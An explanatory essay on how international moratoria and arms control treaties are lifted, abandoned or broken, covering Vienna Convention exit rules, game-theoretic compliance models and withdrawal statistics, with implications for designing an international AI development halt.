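# How international moratoria and arms control treaties last or end, and what that implies for an AI halt

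## How international restrictions bind states and how they end

International restrictions are commitments by states to limit or stop an activity, such as testing nuclear weapons, hunting whales or deploying a class of missile. Many are arms control treaties. Others are moratoria, which are suspensions that states declare or agree to and present as temporary. Some restrictions have outlasted their original purpose, while others lost members or broke down within a few years. This history is relevant to proposals for an AI halt, an international agreement to stop or cap the development of more capable AI systems.

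This section covers whether states could lift a restriction once they no longer needed it, and whether it would hold for as long as they did need it. Lifting means that the parties jointly end or relax a restriction under its own rules, and collapse means that it stops holding while the reason for it remains.

An international restriction can be hard to lift but fairly easy to leave, because lifting it takes a joint decision and leaving takes only one government. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Helfer distinguishes withdrawal, which is open to a single state, from termination, formal suspension and limits on a treaty's duration, which are collective acts. One article of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines gives the treaty unlimited duration, so it stays in force until the parties agree to end it, but also allows any party to withdraw if it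 explains its reasons in full.

A restriction collapses if it ends while the danger persists, even if the state that brought it down followed every rule of withdrawal. The parties may disagree about whether the danger persists, so one government may consider the restriction lifted while another considers it collapsed.

### Four legal forms

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, for example, bound the United States and the Soviet Union. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work, requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Treaties can be difficult to relax. The parties may agree to amend one, but under Article 40 the amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, and the old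 text still governs relations between that party and the rest. Unless the treaty provides another method, a state that wants to keep a ban can therefore continue to hold the other parties to it. A separate agreement among the others rarely helps, since Article 41 bars such agreements from affecting the rights of the remaining parties.

Some treaties set up a body whose members can adopt and change rules by vote. The International Whaling Commission adopted its moratorium on commercial whaling this way in 1982. Adopting, changing or repealing such a rule requires three-quarters of the votes cast, so just over a quarter of the votes can block it.

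In a parallel unilateral moratorium, each state announces its own restraint without a common treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in this way in late 1958. Such an announcement can still create a legal obligation. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that codifies international law, adopted ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations, drawing heavily on the International Court of Justice's 1974 judgments about French atmospheric nuclear tests. A declaration, written or oral, may bind a state if someone with authority to commit the state, such as a head of government or foreign minister, makes it publicly, in clear and specific terms, and shows a will to be bound. The state cannot then revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied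 on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Many diplomatic statements do not meet these conditions. Under the principles, a promise must be read narrowly if its scope is in doubt, and one state's declaration places no duty on another state unless that state clearly accepts it. In April 1995, the permanent members of the Security Council made statements to the Conference on Disarmament. Non-nuclear states doubted that the statements bound anyone, and the Commission thought the statements' content justified this doubt.

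A political declaration is a joint text that states endorse without intending to be legally bound. In Dublin in 2022, more than 80 states endorsed one on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. A government that changes its mind can withdraw without giving notice or breaching a treaty, though it may face political consequences.

### The default rules of treaty law

Negotiators can write any exit rules they like, and the Vienna Convention supplies defaults where they write none. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) counts thirteen articles of the Convention on termination, denunciation and withdrawal. Denunciation and withdrawal both mean one state lawfully leaving a treaty by giving notice. Four articles matter most for restrictions, and their full wording is in the British foreign ministry's edition of the Convention (FCDO, 1980).

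Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may leave, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties can therefore act together to end even a treaty of unlimited duration. But unless the treaty sets an easier method, any single party can block a joint termination.

Article 56 covers treaties that contain no exit clause. It presumes that parties may not leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer recounts that the wording was a compromise. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the International Law Commission in 1957, assumed that such treaties last until all parties agree to end them, with exceptions for some kinds, such as alliances and commercial treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock later proposed listing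 the kinds of treaty that states could leave, including commercial treaties, alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, and the kinds that would continue indefinitely, including treaties of peace and disarmament. The drafters disagreed over the lists and settled on a general reference to the treaty's nature and the parties' intent. As a result, a lawyer could argue either side of whether a state may leave a disarmament treaty that has no exit clause.

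Security agreements often have no exit clause. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, more than half of the security agreements lacked one, although most treaties in the sample were bilateral.

Practice under Article 56 is mixed. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the withdrawal, on different legal grounds, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the treaty. International organizations have been more lenient. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority in 2026, know of none that refused to let a member withdraw, even where its founding treaty did not address withdrawal. Their evidence leaves out treaties without a permanent secretariat, so it is less informative about arms control.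 Drafters could forbid exit outright, but Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, was unaware of any international instrument that does so.

Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties must act unanimously to terminate it, or to suspend it for everyone or against the offender. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend its obligations towards the offender. If the treaty is one where a single party's breach radically changes the position of all, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations towards every party. A ban on a decisive weapon plausibly fits that description, since a state that keeps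 complying while a rival arms may be worse off than with no treaty. One serious violation of such a ban could therefore allow every other party to lawfully stop complying.

Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Hungary made this argument after announcing in 1992 that it was ending a 1977 treaty on a system of dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice considered the argument alongside the stability of treaty relations and ruled against Hungary in 1997.

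The article gives little help to a state that believes a restriction has served its purpose. If the negotiators expected the danger to pass, its passing does not count as unforeseen. A duty to refrain from something also generally becomes no more burdensome once the danger has gone. States that want a restriction to end when the reason for it does would do better to write that into the text.

A state that invokes one of the Convention's own grounds must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. When a treaty ends, Article 70 releases the parties from performing it further but does not affect the rights and obligations already created by performing it.

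### How restrictions end

Restrictions end in seven main ways, some of which can overlap.

- Expiry: the restriction reaches an end date that the parties set in advance. New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years with a possible extension of up to five, and expired in February 2026.
- Joint lifting: the parties repeal or relax the restriction by whatever vote or consent its rules require.
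- Replacement: all the parties conclude a later treaty on the same subject. Under Article 59 the earlier one terminates if they intended the new treaty to govern, or if the two are too incompatible to apply together.
- Withdrawal: one state leaves. A bilateral treaty then ends, while a multilateral treaty normally continues among the rest, even if membership drops below the number it needed to enter into force. Some treaties depart from this default. The 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for instance, lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties.
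- Suspension: performance stops for a time while the treaty remains in being. Article 72 obliges the parties to refrain from acts that would obstruct its resumption. Suspension can also happen informally, and a treaty that everyone ignores for long enough falls into desuetude, in force on paper and dead in practice.
- Open breach: a state violates the treaty while remaining a party to it.
- Circumvention under another name: a state carries on with the activity under a label that the rule does not cover, or adopts a convenient reading of an ambiguous term. Critics of Japan's whaling under research permits made this charge.

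Expiry and replacement do not fit neatly into either lifting or collapse. A new treaty may keep the old limits, tighten them or quietly drop them. If a treaty expires on schedule while the arms race it was meant to contain continues, it has collapsed in the sense used here, even though nobody violated it.

### Exit devices

A notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect. The most common lengths are six and twelve months, according to Helfer. The departing state must keep complying during this time and remains responsible for any breach it commits, which discourages a government from quitting one day and doing the forbidden thing the next. The state may also revoke its notice before the withdrawal takes effect. The protection a notice period gives depends on how quickly a state can break out, meaning move from compliance to a prohibited capability before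 others can respond. Six months' notice adds modestly to the warning if a state needs three years to build a weapon after leaving, but it is almost all the warning rivals get if the state can lawfully prepare everything beforehand and finish in a week.

Most treaties do not require a state to justify its withdrawal. Arms control agreements often do, through a supreme-interests clause, which allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty required the withdrawing party to describe those events. Because the withdrawing state judges for itself whether it has met the condition, the clause is less strict than it looks. The other parties do get a public statement of reasons that they can dispute.

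An objection is a formal opt-out that frees a member from one rule while it stays in the treaty. The treaty has to provide for objections specifically, because under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention a state by default withdraws from the whole treaty or not at all. Norway used an objection against the whaling moratorium. An escape clause instead lets a state set an obligation aside, usually for a limited time and in exceptional circumstances such as a national emergency.

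A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it. It matters mainly when the parties cannot agree, because deadlock then ends a restriction that would have continued under a treaty of unlimited duration. A minority that could block the repeal of an open-ended ban could therefore end a ban that needs periodic renewal. Parties can also make a fixed-term restriction indefinite, as they did in 1995 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had entered into force in 1970 for twenty-five years.

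A relaxation condition ties the end of a restriction to a stated test instead of a date. It is only as useful as the procedure for deciding whether the test has been met. If every party must agree that it has, each can veto lifting the restriction.

### Why an AI halt raises both worries

A common argument for an AI halt is that researchers need time to learn how to make much more capable systems safe. By that reasoning, the halt should end when they succeed. But safety is a matter of degree, and experts may never fully agree on whether systems are safe enough. Some governments or firms might also come to prefer the halt for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or an existing lead. If lifting the halt required wide consent, the halt could then continue long after the danger had receded, and people would miss whatever medical, scientific and economic gains the forbidden systems would have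 brought.

The opposite worry is that the halt would fail early. If more capable AI confers large military or commercial advantages, a state gains most by leaving or cheating while its rivals still comply. Each government must also consider that the others face the same temptation. A notice period of a few months might give little protection if a state could quickly resume development with chips and staff it already had.

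Some ways of protecting a halt against ending too early, such as omitting a sunset clause so that it can't lapse through deadlock, also make it more likely to outlast its purpose. Preventing one problem only partly conflicts with preventing the other, because joint lifting and unilateral withdrawal are governed by separate provisions. Negotiators could in principle make it easy for the parties to end a halt together but slow or difficult for one to leave alone, if the most important states would agree to those terms.

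## Theories of why states stay in or leave treaties

A government that joins a restriction gives up some freedom in return for restraint by others, without knowing how its interests or theirs will change. Legal scholars and political scientists use this uncertainty to explain why treaties contain exit clauses. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain when states comply. Lifting a restriction by vote is simpler to analyse because much depends on the size of the majority needed.

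### Exit clauses as insurance

A state that can leave if an agreement turns out badly risks less by joining. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that easy exit therefore brings more states into a treaty and lets them accept deeper commitments, which require larger changes in their behavior. But once the treaty is in force, states may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. States that would rather cooperate also invest less in complying, because they fear that their partners will soon leave.

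Negotiators look for limits on exit that deter opportunists without discouraging the states they want to join. Limits that are too tight may prevent agreement, or lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Few treaties outside trade have credible penalties for leaving, so deterrence has to come from damage to a departing state's reputation, the loss of membership benefits, or pressure from outside the treaty.

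How much a state loses by leaving a treaty depends on the kind of benefit the treaty provides. A state that leaves a free-trade agreement loses the lower tariffs, so even a generous exit clause carries little risk. But a state that leaves an ozone treaty still benefits from the ozone layer that others protect. Arms limits are similar at first, because the departing state enjoys its rivals' restraint until they respond. For such treaties, Helfer suggests delaying entry into force until enough states have ratified, or ending the treaty if membership falls too low. A small group could also require every member to ratify and then rule out unilateral exit. The drafters of a 2003 convention on the Caspian Sea removed a withdrawal clause so that none of the five coastal states could leave alone.

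It is less clear that exit makes commitments deeper. Richardson and Staehler's *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* models governments unsure of their future domestic policies. This uncertainty makes cooperation attractive but may also lead a government to renege. In the model, governments do best to cooperate less deeply from the start if exit is possible. Both arguments could be right. If governments can renege anyway, an exit clause might allow deeper commitments than a treaty without one, but shallower ones than if promises were unbreakable.

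Evidence on participation is also mixed. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds of attracting another signatory were more than ten times as high for treaties requiring over twelve months' notice of withdrawal as for those requiring exactly twelve. Treaties with shorter notice did worse than both. This seems to contradict the idea that easy exit draws states in, but long notice also protects each member against sudden departures by others, and states may value that protection more than the freedom to leave quickly. The result is fragile, because only about 2% of the treaties had such long notice and the effect was negative in data for 1994 to 2004.

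The political scientist Barbara Koremenos sees limited duration and exit clauses as ways for states to deal with uncertainty. As Helfer recounts, she and two co-authors conjectured in 2001 that states would want more flexibility when they knew less about the future, when they disagreed more sharply over how to divide the gains, and when more of them took part. Flexibility lets states cooperate without committing to terms that may later become undesirable. But renegotiation takes effort, and states may interpret flexible terms to suit themselves.

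An exit clause suits a shock that hits one state, because it releases only the state that uses it. A fixed term is better suited to uncertainty that all the parties share, such as whether a danger will persist, because it makes them all reconsider the treaty at the same time, when they know more than they did at the start.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how negotiators design exit clauses. By Helfer's account, they found longer notice periods in treaties where states are tempted to cheat. They also found longer initial waiting periods, during which no state may withdraw, in treaties where the main worry was whether a government could bind itself and its successors.

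Such patterns suggest that negotiators choose these clauses deliberately, but habit also influences the choice. Peacock and colleagues found that states prefer notice periods like those in treaties they have already signed. A state that had signed four such treaties had roughly twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one. The researchers suggest that the same officials advise on many treaties and come to prefer familiar wording, or want to vindicate their earlier advice. The researchers expect states to analyze the terms more carefully when the stakes are high, so the finding may apply less to arms control.

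### Exit and breach

Game theorists usually give each state two options, cooperating and defecting. Helfer objects that "defecting" covers both violating a treaty and lawfully leaving it. A violator often acts in secret and keeps its seat in the treaty's institutions. A state that leaves does so publicly and loses its say in how the treaty develops. However, the treaty's own sanctions no longer apply to it, and its exit doesn't give the remaining parties a right to suspend their obligations.

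The remaining parties can still use trade sanctions or withhold aid, but each would prefer that another state take on the burden. They may also want to keep departure easy in case they wish to leave themselves. A serious threat to security can override these considerations. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency insisted that the Security Council could still intervene.

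Helfer argues that some states leave a treaty openly, when they could cheat quietly, because they want to change the treaty rather than escape it. If states need a common rule but prefer different ones, as with radio frequencies, secret deviation achieves nothing, while a public threat to leave may persuade the others to renegotiate. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, then took the notice back after getting the changes it wanted. This explanation works less well for arms limits, where a state can gain by secretly doing what its rivals have given up.

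Leaving a treaty may do little damage to a state's reputation if the state rarely leaves treaties, follows the procedure and can point to changed circumstances. It does more damage if the state has taken the treaty's benefits and leaves before doing its part. Helfer cites the worry that a member of the NPT could build nuclear facilities for civilian use, withdraw on ninety days' notice and then use them to make weapons. Many investment treaties bar withdrawal for ten years and continue to protect existing investments after the treaty ends, to prevent similar abuse.

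### When compliance pays

Many restrictions resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Neither has a reason to cooperate if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, each can punish the other's violations later, which may deter both from defecting.

Suppose two states each receive a payoff of c per period while both comply with an agreement. A state that secretly violates it receives a larger payoff, t, per period while the other still complies. Once neither complies, each receives p per period, which is less than c. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff a period from now, so a patient state has a δ close to 1. The other state detects the violation after L periods and then stops complying for good.

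Expressed as an average per period, with later periods discounted, permanent compliance is worth c. Violation is worth t(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L, which combines the gain before detection with the lower payoff afterwards. Compliance pays if c is at least as large, which gives the condition:

δ^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − p)

With c = 3, t = 5 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a state does better by complying as long as the lag is at most about 6.6 periods. At δ = 0.8, the limit is about 3.1. If a period is a year, the more patient state would comply even if detection took six years, while the less patient one would cheat if it took four. The lag runs until the other state responds, so it includes time spent arguing over the evidence.

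The condition accounts only for the temptation to cheat, not for what a state loses if its rival cheats. Fear of that loss could lead a government to leave the treaty first, even when the rival intends to comply.

Helfer points out that the basic Prisoner's Dilemma treats each state as a single rational actor and fixes the payoffs in advance. The condition above also assumes that the violator knows the detection lag, and the result depends on each of these assumptions.

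Payoffs may change with technology and politics. If t rises from 5 to 7, the longest tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 falls from 6.6 periods to 3.8. If the danger passes and p rises above c, no detection system could make compliance worthwhile. Both states would then do better without the restriction and have good reason to lift it.

A state might also expect the restriction to end soon for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. If it puts the chance of this at 5% per period, its effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.855 and the tolerable lag falls to about 4.4 periods. Even a perfectly patient state would discount the future by the risk of collapse. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies a related game, in which one long-lived player meets a series of short-lived ones and play may end permanently after any period. Assumptions about how play ends can also distort the standard predictions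 about payoffs in that game.

Uncertainty about detection doesn't necessarily encourage cheating. Suppose a violator faces the same chance of detection in every period. At δ = 0.9, a state then does better by complying if the average lag before detection is nine periods or less. If the lag were fixed, the limit would be 6.6 periods. The difference arises because unusually early detection hurts a violator more than unusually late detection helps it. However, states act on their own estimates of the risk, so a government that overrates its ability to hide a violation may cheat even when inspectors are good.

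Several actors within a state can also affect whether it keeps a treaty. Helfer reports the conventional view that the US president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, while Congress can cause a breach by refusing to fund what the treaty requires. These actors may differ in patience. With the payoffs above, detection after five periods would deter an official with a δ of 0.9 but not a leader with a δ of 0.8 who is near the end of a term.

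People also care about more than their payoffs. In a 1984 experiment that Helfer describes, John Orbell and colleagues let players leave a Prisoner's Dilemma in return for a fixed sum. Defectors left in greater numbers than cooperators, although the researchers had expected the opposite because cooperators earned less by staying. They attributed the result to an ethical or group-minded impulse among those who stayed. It is hard to know how far this applies to governments.

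### What a notice period changes

A notice period reduces the surprise gain from lawful withdrawal. Suppose rivals need R periods to respond after they learn that a state is leaving, and the treaty requires N periods of notice. The departing state must comply during the notice period, so its head start is R − N periods. It does at least as well by staying in as by leaving if δ^(R − N) is at least (t − c)/(t − p).

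If rivals need nine periods to respond, a state with a δ of 0.9 and the payoffs above would gain by leaving without notice, since nine exceeds the threshold of 6.6. If the state must give three periods' notice, its head start shrinks to six periods and it does better by staying. If the notice period is at least as long as the rivals' response time, the departing state gains nothing from surprise and receives p instead of c.

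This calculation assumes that rivals can prepare during the notice period, although the treaty still binds them. In a multilateral treaty, they may have to give their own notice before they can respond in kind. The calculation also assumes that the departing state has not already built up its capability lawfully, as the state in Helfer's NPT example has.

A notice period does not deter secret violation, because a state that cheats gives no notice. With a detection lag of eight periods and a δ of 0.9, a state gains by cheating even if a long notice period has made open withdrawal unattractive. Lengthening the notice period without improving inspection could therefore make a dissatisfied state more likely to cheat.

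### When a violator can win a lasting advantage

The model so far assumes that both states' payoffs fall to p after detection. But a violator might gain an advantage before detection that its rival cannot undo, such as a weapon that stops others from catching up. If the violator instead receives w per period after detection, a state does at least as well by complying only if c is at least t(1 − δ^L) + wδ^L.

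A modest advantage makes the condition stricter. Raising w from 1 to 2 cuts the longest tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 from 6.6 periods to 3.8. If w is as large as c, the condition fails because the violator gains before detection and loses nothing afterwards. The threat of retaliation then cannot deter it, however patient it is.

Inspection can still help if the advantage takes time to build, because the other parties might detect the violation and respond before the advantage becomes permanent. Suppose detection takes three periods, δ is 0.9, and the violator from then on gets 4 per period if it has secured the advantage and 1 if it has not. Cheating pays once its chance of success exceeds about 42%, so a government could find it worthwhile even if it thought failure more likely than success.

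### Lifting by vote

If changing a rule requires a share q of the votes, any group with more than 1 − q of the votes can keep the rule in place. For example, with 40 members voting and a three-quarters requirement, 30 votes are needed to lift a restriction, and 11 are enough to keep it.

Members of a blocking minority can have different reasons for keeping a rule, including reasons unrelated to its original purpose. Some may believe that the danger persists, while others may want to please voters, protect an industry that benefits from the ban, or trade their votes for concessions on something else. Evidence that the danger has passed would sway only the first group.

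A high voting threshold protects whatever rule is already in place. If adopting and repealing a restriction both take three-quarters of the votes, a restriction needs 30 supporters out of 40 to pass but only 11 to survive. It can therefore last for decades after most members have turned against it, as critics of the whaling moratorium complain.

When lifting a halt requires unanimous agreement, one party can block it even if all the others favour it. If each of 20 parties had an independent 95% chance of agreeing that the danger had passed, all 20 would agree only about 36% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because governments influence one another.

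Members joining or abstaining can change whether a vote to lift a moratorium passes. Suppose lifting it requires a three-quarters majority, and 30 members are in favour and ten opposed, which is just enough. If one new opponent joins, the share in favour falls to 73%, and that side needs three new supporters to restore its majority. Each member recruited to keep the moratorium therefore offsets three recruited to lift it. If only votes cast count, however, persuading one opponent to abstain would also restore the majority.

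A frustrated majority can also threaten to leave. According to Helfer, the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to pressure them, and rejoined after they changed their behaviour. A blocking minority might accept a partial relaxation rather than lose the restriction altogether. Easy exit therefore makes an outdated restriction easier to lift, but it gives the same bargaining power to states that want to weaken one that is still needed.

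## How often states leave treaties

States seldom withdraw from treaties, but they do so more often than most legal scholars once assumed from a few famous cases. In 2005 Helfer published the first broad count, which drew on the treaty records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Council of Europe and other bodies. Between 1945 and 2004, states filed 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the UN, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

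### Counts of withdrawals

A few treaties account for many of the exits. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member by the end of 2004. Helfer infers that some treaties turn out badly for many of their parties, which then leave as a group.

Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of the 265 treaties dating from 1945 to 1949, 37 (14%) had lost one. Helfer suggests that states withdraw to abandon outdated treaties, or that treaties have a typical shelf life. Older treaties have also had more time to lose a member. But if the risk were the same every year, 14% over some 57 years would mean about 0.26% a year for each treaty. At that rate, about 6% of treaties averaging 25 years of age would have lost a member, well above the actual 3.5%. So exits probably come late in a treaty's life, or the early postwar treaties were unusually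 prone to them.

Helfer left out bilateral treaties, partly because the records on them are poorer and partly because one party's exit ends such a treaty. His data therefore omit the ABM Treaty and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, two prominent arms control agreements that the United States left. He notes that withdrawals from bilateral treaties are much more numerous. He also excluded treaties without an exit clause and withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect, and the treaty records do not cover threats to leave. His totals count every exit equally, whether a small state leaves an obsolete convention or a great power leaves an arms control treaty.

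Other counts give quite different totals. In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen identified over 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 in the UN's archive of registered treaties. Withdrawals peaked during periods of global change such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties or treaties protecting people from physical abuse by the state. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all heavily invested in international cooperation, were among the states most prone to leaving, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined.

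Bang-Jensen explains this by distinguishing principled exits, in which a state rejects a treaty's norms, from pragmatic exits, in which it wants to avoid the consequences of violating them. Several early ILO conventions restricted women's work in the name of protecting them. States with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave these conventions than states with weak ones. A high exit rate in labour treaties may therefore reflect states individually dropping outdated rules, and is weak evidence of how well a needed restriction would hold.

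Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a narrower definition of exit and finds far fewer. It counts only unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a multilateral treaty while the others remain bound, and excludes coordinated ones such as the winding up of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Schmidt found 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties. That is about one exit for every 130 ratifications, roughly a sixth of Helfer's rate. The narrower definition cannot fully explain the gap, because Schmidt also counts more than twice as many ratifications as Helfer, from fewer than half as many treaties. Depending on the dataset, states have withdrawn from between 0.8% and 4.8% of their treaty commitments.

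Exits from international organizations are also uncommon. States have left about 200 times since 1945, across 493 organizations. They were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences diverged from those of other members, or when other members had already left. Nationalism has not been the main driver of these departures.

### What leaving costs

States may rarely leave treaties because leaving harms them. Schmidt tested this by examining how readily other states ratified agreements with a state that had just left a treaty. He compared the departing state's fellow members with states outside the treaty, before and after the exit. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, a drop in ratification among fellow members alone suggests that the exit caused it. He used only the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty, citing von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's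 finding that one exit makes others more likely. Other states would have seen later exits coming, so those exits might have affected relations before they happened.

After a state left a treaty, its fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. States outside the treaty did not react similarly, although they also knew about the exit. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages particular relationships more than it damages a state's general reputation. Exits that attracted more attention reduced cooperation more, and only exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects. When France left the agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they already knew of its intentions.

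The average loss from leaving a treaty is modest, and a government that believes its security depends on leaving an arms limit would probably accept it. Schmidt did not try to measure losses of informal cooperation or secret alliances. The average may also understate what a typical state would lose, because governments are more likely to leave when they expect the consequences to be mild.

### Domestic commitment

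A government's behavior towards an international agreement also depends on how the agreement was approved at home. The United States can make a binding international commitment in two ways. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement rests on a simple majority in both houses of Congress or on the president's own powers. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* covers 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which 5% were treaties. By the end of the study, 20% of the agreements had lapsed, after an average of 7.3 years.

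Nyarko used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and accounts for agreements still in force when the data ended. Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate. A typical treaty seems to have had about a 14% chance of ending within the study period, and a typical executive agreement about 39%. I converted these percentages from the 0.15 and 0.5 that Nyarko gives as chances, which seem to be cumulative hazards (the summed risks of successive years). They are close to the 0.14 and 0.4 that he also reports.

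Nyarko attributes the difference to the political difficulty of winning a Senate vote, which only a committed president would take on. If so, the treaty form may be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of it, and choosing it would not make a reluctant government reliable. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The treaty form was associated with a 73% lower yearly risk of ending when presidents had little support in the Senate, and a 69% lower risk when they had more. He calls this result preliminary.

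His data are also of limited use for studying arms control. Only 6% of the agreements were multilateral, and only 1% of the defense agreements were treaties. He counts an agreement as ended once the State Department drops it from its annual list, whatever the reason. START I, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that expired in 2009, therefore counts the same as a treaty that one side abandoned.

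Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties are more fragile if they passed without domestic opposition. Trade agreements have often passed narrowly after long disputes between exporters and protected industries, and the exporters who won are organized and ready to defend them. Investment treaties met little resistance, so hardly anyone defended them when tribunals began to rule against governments. Nzelibe adds that investment treaties often bind only one side in practice. A rich country whose laws already forbid seizing property without compensation gives up little by promising not to do so, and a poorer partner can defect without fearing an equivalent response.

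This need not contradict Nyarko. Both scholars trace durability to political effort, and although a two-thirds vote requires broad agreement, winning that agreement can take a lot of effort or very little. Nzelibe's evidence consists mainly of trade treaties, investment treaties and the statute of the International Criminal Court, and he did not count how many consensus treaties have survived. His argument applies only partly to arms limits. Rivals can retaliate in kind, as trading partners can, but few arms limits benefit a domestic industry the way lower tariffs benefit exporters.

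### Studies of arms control agreements

The large datasets contain few agreements in which rivals gave up something of military value. Studies that focus on such agreements have small samples and measure different things.

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) lists 29 agreements since 1919 in which military rivals accepted limits on forces or weapons, or demilitarized some area. One never entered into force. Of the other 28, 10 (about a third) are still in force, 16 are no longer valid, one has been replaced and one is suspended.

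Most of the surviving treaties cover a limited territory or settle a local conflict. They include the treaties on Svalbard and the Åland Islands from the early 1920s and the 1936 convention on the Turkish Straits. Six of the 29 treaties capped or eliminated weapons that great powers held in peacetime: the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Five of these are no longer in force, and the CFE Treaty is suspended.

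The list does not distinguish controls that were lifted from those that collapsed. Both the Western European Union's arms controls of 1954 and the Minsk agreements of 2015 on eastern Ukraine are listed as no longer valid. But by Lippert's account, the states behind the 1954 controls were building trust with one another, while war followed the Minsk agreements.

In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) assessed which of 22 such agreements had succeeded. He used qualitative comparative analysis, coding each agreement for a few conditions and looking for combinations that accompanied success or failure. Agreements tended to fail when they limited the national arsenals of rival great powers. They also tended to fail when great powers were rivals and the agreement gave no international organization or other body a role in carrying it out. He argues that national limits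 are hard to sustain because states move resources into weapons the agreement does not cover, and because alliances change while the limits stay fixed.

Lippert's supplementary figures give a rough average success score for different kinds of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreements with national limits score about 0.48, compared with 0.76 for those without them. Agreements that delegate tasks to an outside body score about 0.79, compared with 0.54 for the rest. Great-power rivalry by itself makes little difference (0.63 against 0.68). There are so few cases that recoding two or three agreements could change these comparisons considerably.

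Classifying an agreement as a success involves judgment. Lippert finds it implausible to call the Minsk agreements successful, since Russia did invade, though he notes that one could do so on the grounds that they may have made an invasion less likely. He accepts that some of his cases are neither clear successes nor clear failures.

Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), avoided this difficulty by measuring only how long agreements stayed in force. It used a dataset of 48 arms control agreements proposed since 1945, which the political scientist Sarah Kreps had compiled to study what helps such agreements enter into force. Only 29 had entered into force. Budlong coded each for four features: a body for settling disputes, provisions for verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a mechanism for transferring technology.

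Budlong found that a nuclear-armed member and the absence of technology transfer were necessary for an agreement to last long, meaning that long-lived agreements generally had both. Having a dispute body was sufficient but not necessary, and so, more surprisingly, was having no verification. She suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification.

Another explanation is that undemanding agreements need no inspectors and give nobody much reason to leave. The dataset uses a broad definition of arms control that includes, for example, the agreement that set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which can operate for decades without either side giving up a weapon. Budlong's measure also doesn't account for compliance, so a treaty that a party secretly violates for years counts as durable. It doesn't adjust for changes in politics or technology either, which she acknowledges may affect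 how long agreements last.

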